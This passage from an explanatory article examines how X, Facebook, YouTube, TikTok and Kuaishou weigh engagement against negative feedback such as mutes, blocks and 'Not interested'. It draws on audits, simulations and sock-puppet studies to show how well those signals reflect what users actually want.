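A past block or mute can affect those other accounts only by changing the model's predictions. The model represents a viewer with a learned embedding combined with recent interactions, so muting one cryptocurrency account could raise the predicted chance of muting similar ones. If that chance rises from 0.02% to 0.1% for a similar account, the account's posts lose another 0.047 points, as much as they would if the chance of a like fell by 9.4 percentage points. If it rises only to 0.03%, they lose 0.006 points, and the viewer probably won't notice.

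The published weights don't show which of these is closer to the truth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because it let people improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want. But the weight only controls how much a predicted negative reaction affects the feed, so this works only if the model also generalises well from the feedback people give.

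A refusal may also take a few minutes to affect the feed. After building a feed, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and it can reuse them if the viewer refreshes and at least 500 are available. Someone who presses "Not interested" and refreshes at once could therefore get posts scored before the press, and might reasonably conclude that the button does nothing.

### Why a block may count for less than a mute

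Blocking is more drastic than muting, but X gives it only about half as much weight. X has not explained why.

The simplest explanation, based on the comment about frequency, is that people on X may block more often than they mute. If frequency accounted for the whole difference, blocks would have to be about 1.9 times as common as mutes. X has not published either rate.

X may also consider a mute more informative than a block about what belongs in a feed. People mute an account because they don't want to see its posts, but they sometimes block one for social reasons that have little to do with its posts. A predicted block would then be weaker evidence than a predicted mute that the viewer would dislike the post.

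The hard filter can't explain the difference, because it removes muted and blocked accounts alike.

Posts likely to provoke blocks can still rank lower than posts likely to provoke mutes, even though blocks carry a smaller weight, because they may also be likely to provoke reports and the penalties add up. A 0.05% chance of a mute lowers a post's score by 0.029 points. A 0.05% chance of a block lowers it by only 0.016, but if the post also has a 0.01% chance of a report, the total rises to 0.039. X may have set the block weight low partly because the report term already penalises the worst of these posts, although the published comment doesn't confirm this.

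### When engagement outweighs aversion

X adds everything into one score, so enough of one signal can make up for any amount of another. Li and Gao (2026) criticise this in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. They divide engagement into quick reactions (likes and reposts) and more thoughtful responses (replies and quotes), and object that a post can rank well on quick reactions alone. With the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the probability of a like adds as much to the score as a rise of one point in the probability of a reply, however unlikely a reply is. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates of this kind ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so one signal can still make up for another after the weights are changed.

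Their alternative is a gate that shrinks the whole score when thoughtful responses are unlikely:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{slow}} - \theta)/s}}$$

$S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, *θ* is a threshold, and *s* sets how sharply the gate closes. The main test used *θ* = 1 and *s* = 0.5. With these values, a post with no predicted replies or quotes keeps 12% of its score, a post exactly at the threshold keeps half, and a post with an $S_{\text{slow}}$ of 2 keeps 88%.

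Li and Gao tested the gate in a simulation based on 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They trained a model to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes, then compared how much exposure different scoring rules gave to 2,500 posts linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to mainstream news. With total exposure held fixed, the gate reduced the low-credibility share by 5%. They also tried 2,083 other sets of weights for the ordinary sum. About 74% of these moved exposure towards low-credibility posts, and none achieved 80% of the gate's effect. X's newer weights for replies and quotes made no significant difference.

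Li and Gao describe the gate as narrowing a gap, which is confusing because, among the posts they used to check the simulation, low-credibility ones already received only about a third as many views on average as mainstream ones. The gate would therefore widen the lead that mainstream sources already had. It also didn't push down posts with misleading claims more than other posts. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that a weighted sum gives posts that attract quick reactions more exposure than a gated score would.

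The same objection seems to apply to refusals, but Li and Gao did not test this. Their model made no predictions about reports, mutes, blocks or "Not interested". The arithmetic does apply to refusals, though. Under the 2026 weights, it takes a 47% chance of a reply to offset a 1% chance of a report, so predicted reports are hard to outweigh. It takes only a 12% chance to offset a 1% chance of a mute, and 6% to offset a 1% chance of a block.

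Offsetting is easiest among friends. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. Suppose a friend posts something infuriating, and the viewer has a 10% chance of replying and a 2% chance of muting the friend. The score is

$$0.10 \times 20 - 0.02 \times 58.8 = 0.82$$

That is more than the post would get if a like were certain. With the ordinary reply weight, the score would be −0.68 and the post would drop to the bottom. The floor for negative scores doesn't prevent the first score, because it applies only when the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones. Here the predicted reply outweighs the predicted mute.

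How often this happens on X depends on whether people are likely to reply to the same posts they are likely to mute. That overlap is plausible for posts that provoke arguments, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers a study in which the feed prioritized engagement. Testing for the overlap directly would require X's predictions of both actions for the same posts.

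Li and Gao's evidence against changing the weights doesn't apply to refusals, since they varied only the weights on positive actions. A large enough penalty works almost like a veto. If the mute weight were −10,000, a 0.1% chance of a mute would subtract 10 points, more than most posts could gain. But 999 out of 1,000 viewers with that prediction would not have muted the author, and many of them might have enjoyed the post. A rule that excluded posts when predicted aversion passed some limit would also wrongly treat some viewers as disliking a post.

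Some trading of aversion against engagement is unavoidable, because almost any post could annoy someone. It is easiest to defend when the predicted aversion is slight and the likely engagement is something the viewer would welcome, such as a friendly reply. The formula can't account for the second condition, because an angry reply earns as many points as a friendly one.

### What the code leaves out

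X has two public repositories that are easy to confuse. The first dates from 2023 and had a major update in September 2025. The August weights belong to the second, a rewrite that X first released in January 2026.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 version of the first repository, which contains about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached its source or something that X had not released. They found 13 missing components that the running system depends on. These include

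- both ranking models,
- the prompts and label definitions for Grok, the language model that labels posts as spam or low quality,
- the settings that turn parts of the system on or off, and
- the real values of the 30 ranking weights.

In the 2025 code, all 30 weights default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. The report weight could be anything from −20,000 to 0. An auditor could therefore see that the system allowed for a report penalty, but not whether the penalty was overwhelming or zero.

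Some of the code also no longer ran. The repository still contained three pipelines from 2023, whose files referred to 36 settings that the 2025 release no longer defined, including the earlier ranker's 17 engagement weights. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported some of these mechanisms as live if they had not checked which code the current feed could reach.

The August 2026 release includes the kind of weights that were missing in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new repository, so their count of 13 gaps doesn't cover it. Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code and weights, and X can change them at any time. The new code also has features that are off by default, including a second scoring method that compares each post with the average of its batch.

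Each term in the sum also includes a prediction, which depends on the trained model and the viewer's own history, so even a complete and current copy of the weights would not be enough to calculate the sum. Bekavac and Mayer recommend combining code with internal data, which EU law allows approved researchers to request, and with sock-puppet audits. In such an audit, a researcher could mute one account and measure whether posts from similar accounts appear less often.

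## When attention is counted as interest

X's formula doesn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. Facebook gave people a separate button for anger, yet for about three years it treated pressing that button as a reason to show more similar posts.

### Facebook's "angry" reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, used internal company documents to trace how the news feed ranked posts based on these reactions. From 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression.

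Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking one post, and a 2% chance of liking a second post but a 3% chance of reacting angrily to it. If an angry reaction counts five times as much as a like and nothing else counts, the first post scores 0.10 and the second scores 0.02 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17, so the second ranks higher. If angry reactions have zero weight, the second post scores 0.02 and ranks lower.

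Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post*'s focus on anger, since all five reactions had the same extra weight. That is a fair correction to the headline, but the equal weights were the mistake, because Facebook measured how strongly people responded and ignored whether the response was favourable. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, publicly told a user that the angry face was a way to show dislike. When people followed this advice to reject a post, Facebook showed them similar ones.

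Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes in 2018, and to that of one and a half in 2020. By 2019, its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, but the company put off treating the emotions differently. In September 2020 it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Afterwards, the data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Facebook adjusted several other weights at the same time, so this change may not explain the whole improvement. The documents also cover only what people saw and did, not whether they liked their feeds better.

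A weight of zero for the angry reaction is easier to defend than a negative one, because the reaction doesn't show what someone is angry about. People who react angrily to a report of police corruption may be angry at the police and grateful for the report, and one Facebook employee pointed out that posts like this can be essential to protest movements.

### When a longer session is worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform could make Facebook's mistake even if it cared only about its users' welfare and had no commercial interest in keeping them active. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

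Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If the item doesn't hook it, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item, but gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the person can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

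The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected benefit to the reflective self, *S*, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the overrun. If *S* would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, so both formulas equal zero.

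This table uses invented numbers, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More hooks | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Many more hooks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A session of 19 videos can be nearly worthless to the person while a session of 20 is twice as good as the starting point, and session length alone doesn't distinguish them. If a platform kept adding hooks, sessions would lengthen from 10 videos to almost 20, and then the person would quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only *p* changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no benefit.

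Content that hooks people may also be better, so hooks are not always bad. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, from 2 when *p* is 0 towards 3 as *p* approaches 1. The benefit then rises with engagement until *p* reaches about 0.68, where the person watches 12 videos and gains 14.7. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising but the benefit falls. A platform that maximises session length would raise *p* to about 0.95, where the person watches almost 30 videos and gains nothing.

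The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That is a value judgement, and people who regret an evening of silly videos may be forgetting how much they needed the rest. The model also assumes that people can predict how much they will gain from a session. In the fourth row of the table, someone who couldn't predict this would still open the app, watch about 21 videos and end up worse off.

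If the model is roughly right, a system should combine signals differently. In the earlier music example, four full plays outweighed one press of the dislike button because each play counted as evidence of liking. But if impulse kept the person listening, those plays may be very weak evidence of what the reflective self values. A press of "Not interested" takes deliberate effort, so it is more likely to come from the reflective self.

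### Full views of unwanted videos

Watch time matters most on feeds that play videos automatically. On Kuaishou's two-column page a click shows some interest, but on its single-video page people don't need to choose anything. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides logs from both kinds of page and several others. The logs cover 27,285 users over a month in 2022, with about 322 million ordinary recommendations and 12 kinds of feedback, including one for refusing a video.

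For about two weeks, Kuaishou also replaced some recommended videos with ones drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. This produced about 1.2 million views of videos that the recommender had not selected for the viewer, which researchers can use to test corrections for the bias introduced by recommending some videos and not others. From more than 200,000 users originally selected, Gao and colleagues kept only those who had seen at least ten of the random videos, so the sample leans towards frequent users.

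In these logs, De Toni and colleagues found that watch time barely distinguishes flagged videos from unflagged ones. In both groups, people tended to watch either almost none of a video or almost all of it. Among flagged videos lasting 7 to 12 seconds, many views ended almost at once and many others lasted about 10 seconds.

A full view is then about as likely for a flagged video as for an unflagged one, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and watching to the end is hardly any evidence that a person won't flag the video. Short views are hardly any evidence about flagging either, although De Toni and colleagues suggest using them as an early sign of unwanted content. Short views may still be a sign of milder dislike, since people leave many unwanted videos unflagged.

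Flagging a video may also add to its watch time. Kuaishou's buttons take several taps to reach, and a ten-second video could finish while someone is looking for them. Some of the full views may therefore result from the attempt to flag the video rather than from horror or curiosity, but in either case it is wrong for a system to count them as interest.

People who flagged a video only on the second viewing had watched it for an average of half a second the first time and 10.7 seconds the second time. A system that relied on watch time would have recorded a sharp rise in interest just as they rejected the video. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may examine unwanted videos more carefully before reporting them. But average watch time also rose, from 2.7 to 10.5 seconds, for repeated videos that nobody flagged, so the increase alone doesn't support that explanation.

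People also describe watching things they don't want. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864, asking about concrete situations such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video. Nearly all had experienced "hesitation", or uncertainty about whether a recommendation interested them. Many also reported "tolerance", or continuing with something after realising they didn't want it. They associated tolerance with wasted time, frustration and less trust in the platform.

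Zou and colleagues then changed how a video platform with millions of users labelled this behaviour, so that tolerance no longer counted as ordinary interest. In live tests, the share of people who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Returning is probably better evidence of benefit than a long session. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but only the reflective self can start one. Zou and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people may come back out of habit.

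### What Twitter users said they wanted

A platform can ask people about each post instead of guessing. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

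The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
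| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |

The first two differences are statistically significant but small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the engagement feed would be at about the 43rd percentile of political tweets in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, the engagement feed did slightly better, so predicted engagement was somewhat useful as a guide to what people wanted. It failed for political tweets, where anger can also produce engagement.

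Twitter's own experiments found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences. The study took snapshots of people's feeds, so it can't show whether either feed made them better off over time. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating about 20 tweets in a row may have tired some of them.

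Milli, Carroll and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan mostly because it had fewer tweets by people on the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. People could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a larger pool might have offered them more civil tweets from the other side.

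### Interpreting other behaviour through a rare refusal

Platforms can't ask users about every post, but some have a button that provides nearly the same information. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button to estimate how much other behaviour reveals about value. They treated value as a hidden variable, meaning that a person either values a notification or doesn't, and the system has to infer which from the person's behaviour. They assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value, and called the button an *anchor* because this assumption fixes the meaning of all the other behaviour.

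A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If the chance of a press on an unwanted notification doesn't depend on what else the person did, then

$$P(\text{unwanted} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{press} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{press} \mid \text{unwanted})}$$

If people press the button on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then 10% of those notifications were unwanted and 90% were valued. If they press it on 0.7% of the notifications they click, 35% were unwanted. The button can therefore help interpret replies and clicks from people who never press it.

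The method fails if people click to find out whether to refuse. Suppose they press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click, which is 1.4% of all the notifications they click. Dividing 1.4% by 2% would imply that 70% were unwanted, when the true figure is still 35%. Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem with three days of data on Twitter's notifications. In their first realistic model, most kinds of engagement made it less likely that a person valued the tweet. They fixed this by letting the chance of a press depend on whether the person had clicked or opened the notification.

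| Behaviour | Probability of value, before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so after the fix a click is only modest evidence of value. The model can also account for combinations of acts. If someone spends a long time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen, the probability of value is 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked the notification, the probability is only 0.64, because they may have stayed for some other reason. A weighted sum like X's would give the extra time the same number of points in both cases.

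These results depend on several further assumptions. The button must carry information about value whatever else the person did, and a press must not influence their other behaviour. A press must also mean the same thing whether or not they clicked first. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They made the strong assumption that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

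The anchor may also be unreliable. Someone might like a tweet and press "See less often" because they don't want notifications about tweets. People who send angry replies may also seldom use the button, in which case the model would count those replies as a sign of value. The 0.93 for replies looks high for this reason, especially as Milli, Belli and Hardt give angry replies as an example of engagement without value. They checked their results mainly by asking whether the order of the behaviours seemed reasonable. This is weak support, because they had already changed the model when an earlier order looked wrong. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, which would be a much better test.

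A system can make a worse mistake if it has no signal whose meaning is known in advance. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, presents an algorithm that works out what feedback means without labels. It assumes that people ignore most of what they see, so a reaction that depends strongly on the item probably means something. One version assumed that people are either satisfied or not, and treated every such reaction as satisfaction. On data from a large image recommendation service, it produced about 34% more dislikes than the existing system. Another version added a third state for active dissatisfaction, which it identified using the dislike button, and its dislike rate was not clearly different from the existing system's.

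### The case for relying on behaviour

The main argument for using behavioural data is its volume. A platform records something for every item it shows, whereas *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) cites an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys. At that rate, a service would have to show about 13,000 surveys to get 100 answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues had full ratings because they recruited people for a study, which a platform can't do for every user and every post.

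People who answer may also differ from those who don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) describes a model that learned to predict ratings from customer service chats. Its predictions suggested that customers who gave no rating had probably had worse experiences than those who did. If so, a company that relied on the ratings would overestimate how satisfied its customers were. This finding is also an inference from behaviour, since nobody knows what the customers who gave no rating would have said.

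TikTok has tried to correct for this kind of bias. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in-feed surveys that ask people whether they liked a video or found it inappropriate. One model predicts how likely each person is to answer, and a second is trained on the answers, with more weight given to people who seldom respond. Schnabel and colleagues applied the same method, inverse-propensity weighting, to ratings. The weighting gives the wrong answer if reluctant users who respond differ from those who don't in ways the first model can't detect.

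The second model can predict answers for people who never complete a survey, so a few answers can influence everyone's feed. After TikTok launched it, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which people called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%. Yu and colleagues also found that the share of people who said they liked a video correlated strongly with the number of daily users. Stated preferences and behaviour may therefore agree more often over days than within a session.

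Another objection to surveys is that the answers can be aspirational. Someone may ask for documentaries but ignore them and enjoy comedies, so a service that followed the request would serve them badly. None of these studies directly tests how common this is. In the Twitter study, people's choices don't look especially high-minded, since they kept the attacks on their opponents and dropped the attacks on their own side. Participants judged tweets they had just read, which probably leaves less room for aspirational answers than asking what kinds of things they would like to see.

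## Tests of whether feedback buttons work

When someone presses "Not interested", a platform can learn what they don't want without a survey, but the button helps only if the platform acts on it. Outside researchers have tested whether YouTube and TikTok do. Two studies of YouTube, carried out within months of each other, seem to disagree. In one, "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and in the other it removed 88%.

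### Volunteers on YouTube

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension. The extension showed most of them a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube's videos and recommendations. Pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history, depending on the group to which the extension had randomly assigned them. In the control group, pressing the button sent nothing.

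Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest.

Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%. These figures come from "high-risk" pairs that the assistants had judged. Tubefilter (2022) gives some of the underlying rates but misreports them as shares of participants. About 39% of pairs were bad in the control group, compared with 35% in both the dislike and "Not interested" groups.

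Bad recommendations were much rarer across all pairs. Mozilla's main results chapter, *Meager and inadequate*, reports a rate of about 2.3% for the control group. At that rate, someone who has rejected one video would get about 23 similar videos in every 1,000 later recommendations. If "Not interested" reduced bad recommendations by 11% here too, 20 or 21 would remain.

Dislikes and "Not interested" may seem similar partly because the extension sent a dislike when it couldn't send "Not interested" for a video, so the two groups sometimes sent the same signal.

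A similar video is also not always unwanted. In one of Mozilla's examples, someone rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau and later got a clip from the same presenter on a different subject. The second recommendation is a failure if the person dislikes the presenter, but not if they were just tired of Trudeau. Mozilla's methods paper, *Quantitative study*, acknowledges that one button press may not justify suppressing a topic forever, and that what people watch afterwards may justify recommending similar videos.

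YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez made a related objection to Android Central, in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. She said that people can block a video or channel but that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She also criticised Mozilla for ignoring how YouTube's systems work.

The fairest test of "Don't recommend channel" by YouTube's own standard is whether it stops recommendations from that channel. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% with the button. The button therefore stopped roughly three quarters of these recommendations, although its name suggests that it should stop all of them. Some people may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but Mozilla doubts that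 this explains every case.

YouTube's objection is less convincing for "Not interested", because nothing in those two words tells people that they are refusing only one video.

### Automated accounts on YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used 140 automated accounts, or sock puppets, instead of volunteers. They ran the accounts in August 2022, about two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, for up to half an hour per video. The topics were the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left and the American political right.

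Liu and colleagues then tried to get rid of each account's topic by having the account repeat a single action 40 times. The accounts testing "Not interested" pressed it on the first on-topic video on the homepage, then refreshed the page. If there was no such video, they only refreshed. Liu and colleagues recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video before and after the 40 repetitions.

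Clicking "Not interested" reduced the on-topic share of the homepage by an average of 88%. The share fell from 42% to 2% for antitheism and from 28% to 10% for the political left. For accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose by an average of 32%, so refreshing can't explain the drop.

The button also did slightly better than deleting watch history. Other accounts removed videos from their history 40 times, enough to delete everything they had watched on the topic, and their on-topic share fell by 77%.

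Pressing "Not interested" on some channels also reduced recommendations from other channels on the same topic. After "Don't recommend channel", the rejected channels almost vanished, but other channels on the topic still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage. After "Not interested", those other channels made up no more than 10%. YouTube says its controls don't filter out topics, but "Not interested" came close when pressed often enough.

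None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues always checked these recommendations by opening the same video on the topic, and they suggest that the video on screen affects them more than anything the account did earlier. Someone trying to escape a topic is therefore likely to be shown more of it whenever they open a video about it.

The experiment was small, with only five accounts testing each action on each topic, so each percentage for a single topic is based on about 50 recommendations. A full run took less than six hours, which is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The accounts also had no tastes of their own, so the experiment can't show whether the button removed videos that a real person would have wanted to keep.

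### Whether people know about the buttons

Liu and colleagues also recruited 300 American adults who had used YouTube. After excluding people who failed attention checks or weren't sure of their answer, they had 258 usable answers about "Not interested". Weighted to match the age and gender of American YouTube users, these answers imply that 44% didn't know the button existed.

The table compares each control's results in the two studies with its results in the survey. Only people who had used a control to remove unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness.

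| Control | Prevented in Mozilla's experiment | Removed from automated accounts' homepages | People who knew of it | Users' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | 45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |

The best-known control got the lowest rating, and the least-known got the highest.

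People gave more feedback when it was easier to give. Participants who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, but when Mozilla left them out, the ratio was about the same and statistically significant.

### Copied accounts on TikTok

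Neither of the two YouTube studies combines realistic behaviour with tight control. Kaplan and colleagues addressed part of the control problem on TikTok with a technique they call cloning, which gives several accounts the same viewing history.

To clone an account, the researchers recorded the messages that the TikTok app sent to the company's servers as the original account watched and skipped videos. They then changed the messages to look as if they came from a new account and resent them. TikTok rejects messages without a valid signature, so the researchers used a running copy of the app to sign each one. TikTok therefore received the same history for the new account, even though that account never played the videos.

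To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then requested the next 200 recommendations for each clone, without reporting any views or skips that might change the feed. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and far more than new accounts' feeds.

In the first test of the controls, six clones of a cooking account each went through 200 videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then pressed "Not interested".

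| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Comparing the first and last rows gives the cleaner test of the button, because both groups watched the videos and only one pressed it. The skipping and pressing groups also differed in whether they watched. Pressing the button reduced the share of cooking videos by 84%, even though TikTok counts a full view as a strong sign of interest. This suggests the button could also help someone who watches a car crash in horror and then presses it. The test doesn't show whether skipping a video and then pressing would work even better.

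The final share of cooking videos, 4.75%, was not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The button presses seem to have removed the interest in cooking that TikTok had inferred, without blocking cooking videos altogether. A person who watches 200 videos a day would still see nine or ten about cooking, which may be fine for someone who is bored with recipes but not for someone recovering from an eating disorder. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint its users.

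They then repeated the comparison in 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of the runs, accounts that pressed "Not interested" got significantly fewer on-topic videos than accounts that skipped. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

The accounts used a language model to decide which videos were on topic from the videos' descriptions, hashtags and similar text. The model missed about a fifth of cooking videos in a check against human judges, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. The accounts were also more persistent than most people, and they didn't develop a new interest to replace the old one. Cooking videos might fade faster for a person who gives them up and starts watching football.

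### Why 11% and 88% can both be right

Mozilla found an effect of 43% for "Don't recommend channel", similar to the 49% found by Liu and colleagues, but the two studies found very different effects for "Not interested". A good explanation has to account for both the similarity and the difference.

YouTube may treat "Don't recommend channel" as an instruction, which mostly takes effect the first time, and "Not interested" as evidence that adds up. Suppose each press of "Not interested" removes 5% of the remaining recommendations on a topic. Two presses would remove 10% and 40 presses would remove 87%. Liu and colleagues' accounts had up to 40 chances to press the button on one topic. In Mozilla's study, only 6,147 people rejected anything, and they rejected an average of five videos each, probably on several topics. Under this assumption, the same button would produce roughly the results that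 each study found. The 5% figure is invented, and the real effect of a press probably varies, but neither study rules out this kind of accumulation.

The watch-history results fit the same pattern. Mozilla's button deleted only the rejected video from the history and left any similar ones, while the automated accounts deleted every video they had watched on the topic.

The controls' effect also depends on where recommendations appear. Mozilla counted recommendations both on the homepage and beside videos, and found the controls slightly less effective beside videos. In Liu and colleagues' study, "Not interested" reduced the on-topic share beside videos by only 9%, which was not statistically significant. If a person's unwanted recommendations were split evenly between the two places, the overall reduction would be about 48%, which accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

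Real people also keep watching videos while they use the feedback buttons, whereas Liu and colleagues' accounts watched nothing while they were pressing "Not interested". One of Mozilla's participants removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough from their history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of others with the same kind of title, and even the rejected video again. If the participant was still watching medical horror stories, that could explain the recommendations. Such viewing can weaken the effect of all the buttons, but it shouldn't favour one over another, because Mozilla assigned the groups at random.

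Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's participants could still use YouTube's own buttons. If people in the control group noticed that "Stop Recommending" did nothing and used those instead, their feeds would have improved and the measured effects would have shrunk.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted videos from channels on a broad topic immediately after the last button press, while Mozilla counted videos similar to a particular rejected one, sometimes months later.

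Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for someone who presses a button now and then. The users' ratings support this, since they put "Don't recommend channel" first and removal from the history second, as Mozilla did. But the ratings are weak evidence, because it is easier to notice that a channel has gone than that a topic has become less common. Liu and colleagues' figures show what "Not interested" can do for someone who presses it on every video about a topic. If each press removed 5% of what remained, it would take 14 presses to halve the topic, and most people would give up before then.

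All three studies measure success by a drop in similar videos. They can therefore detect when a recommender still wrongly infers an interest after a user rejects a video, but not when it wrongly infers a dislike from that rejection. Google's own simulation of responsiveness has the same limitation.

### When an account starts watching again

The effect of a refusal may also fade. After the 200 videos in which the TikTok accounts skipped or pressed "Not interested", Kaplan and colleagues had half the accounts resume watching on-topic videos while the other half kept refusing them. They counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching got significantly more on-topic videos over the next 200 than its counterpart did.

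| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Relapses followed 11 of the 15 periods of skipping but only 5 of the 15 periods of pressing. A relapse here means that the two accounts' feeds diverged, not necessarily that the topic became as common as before.

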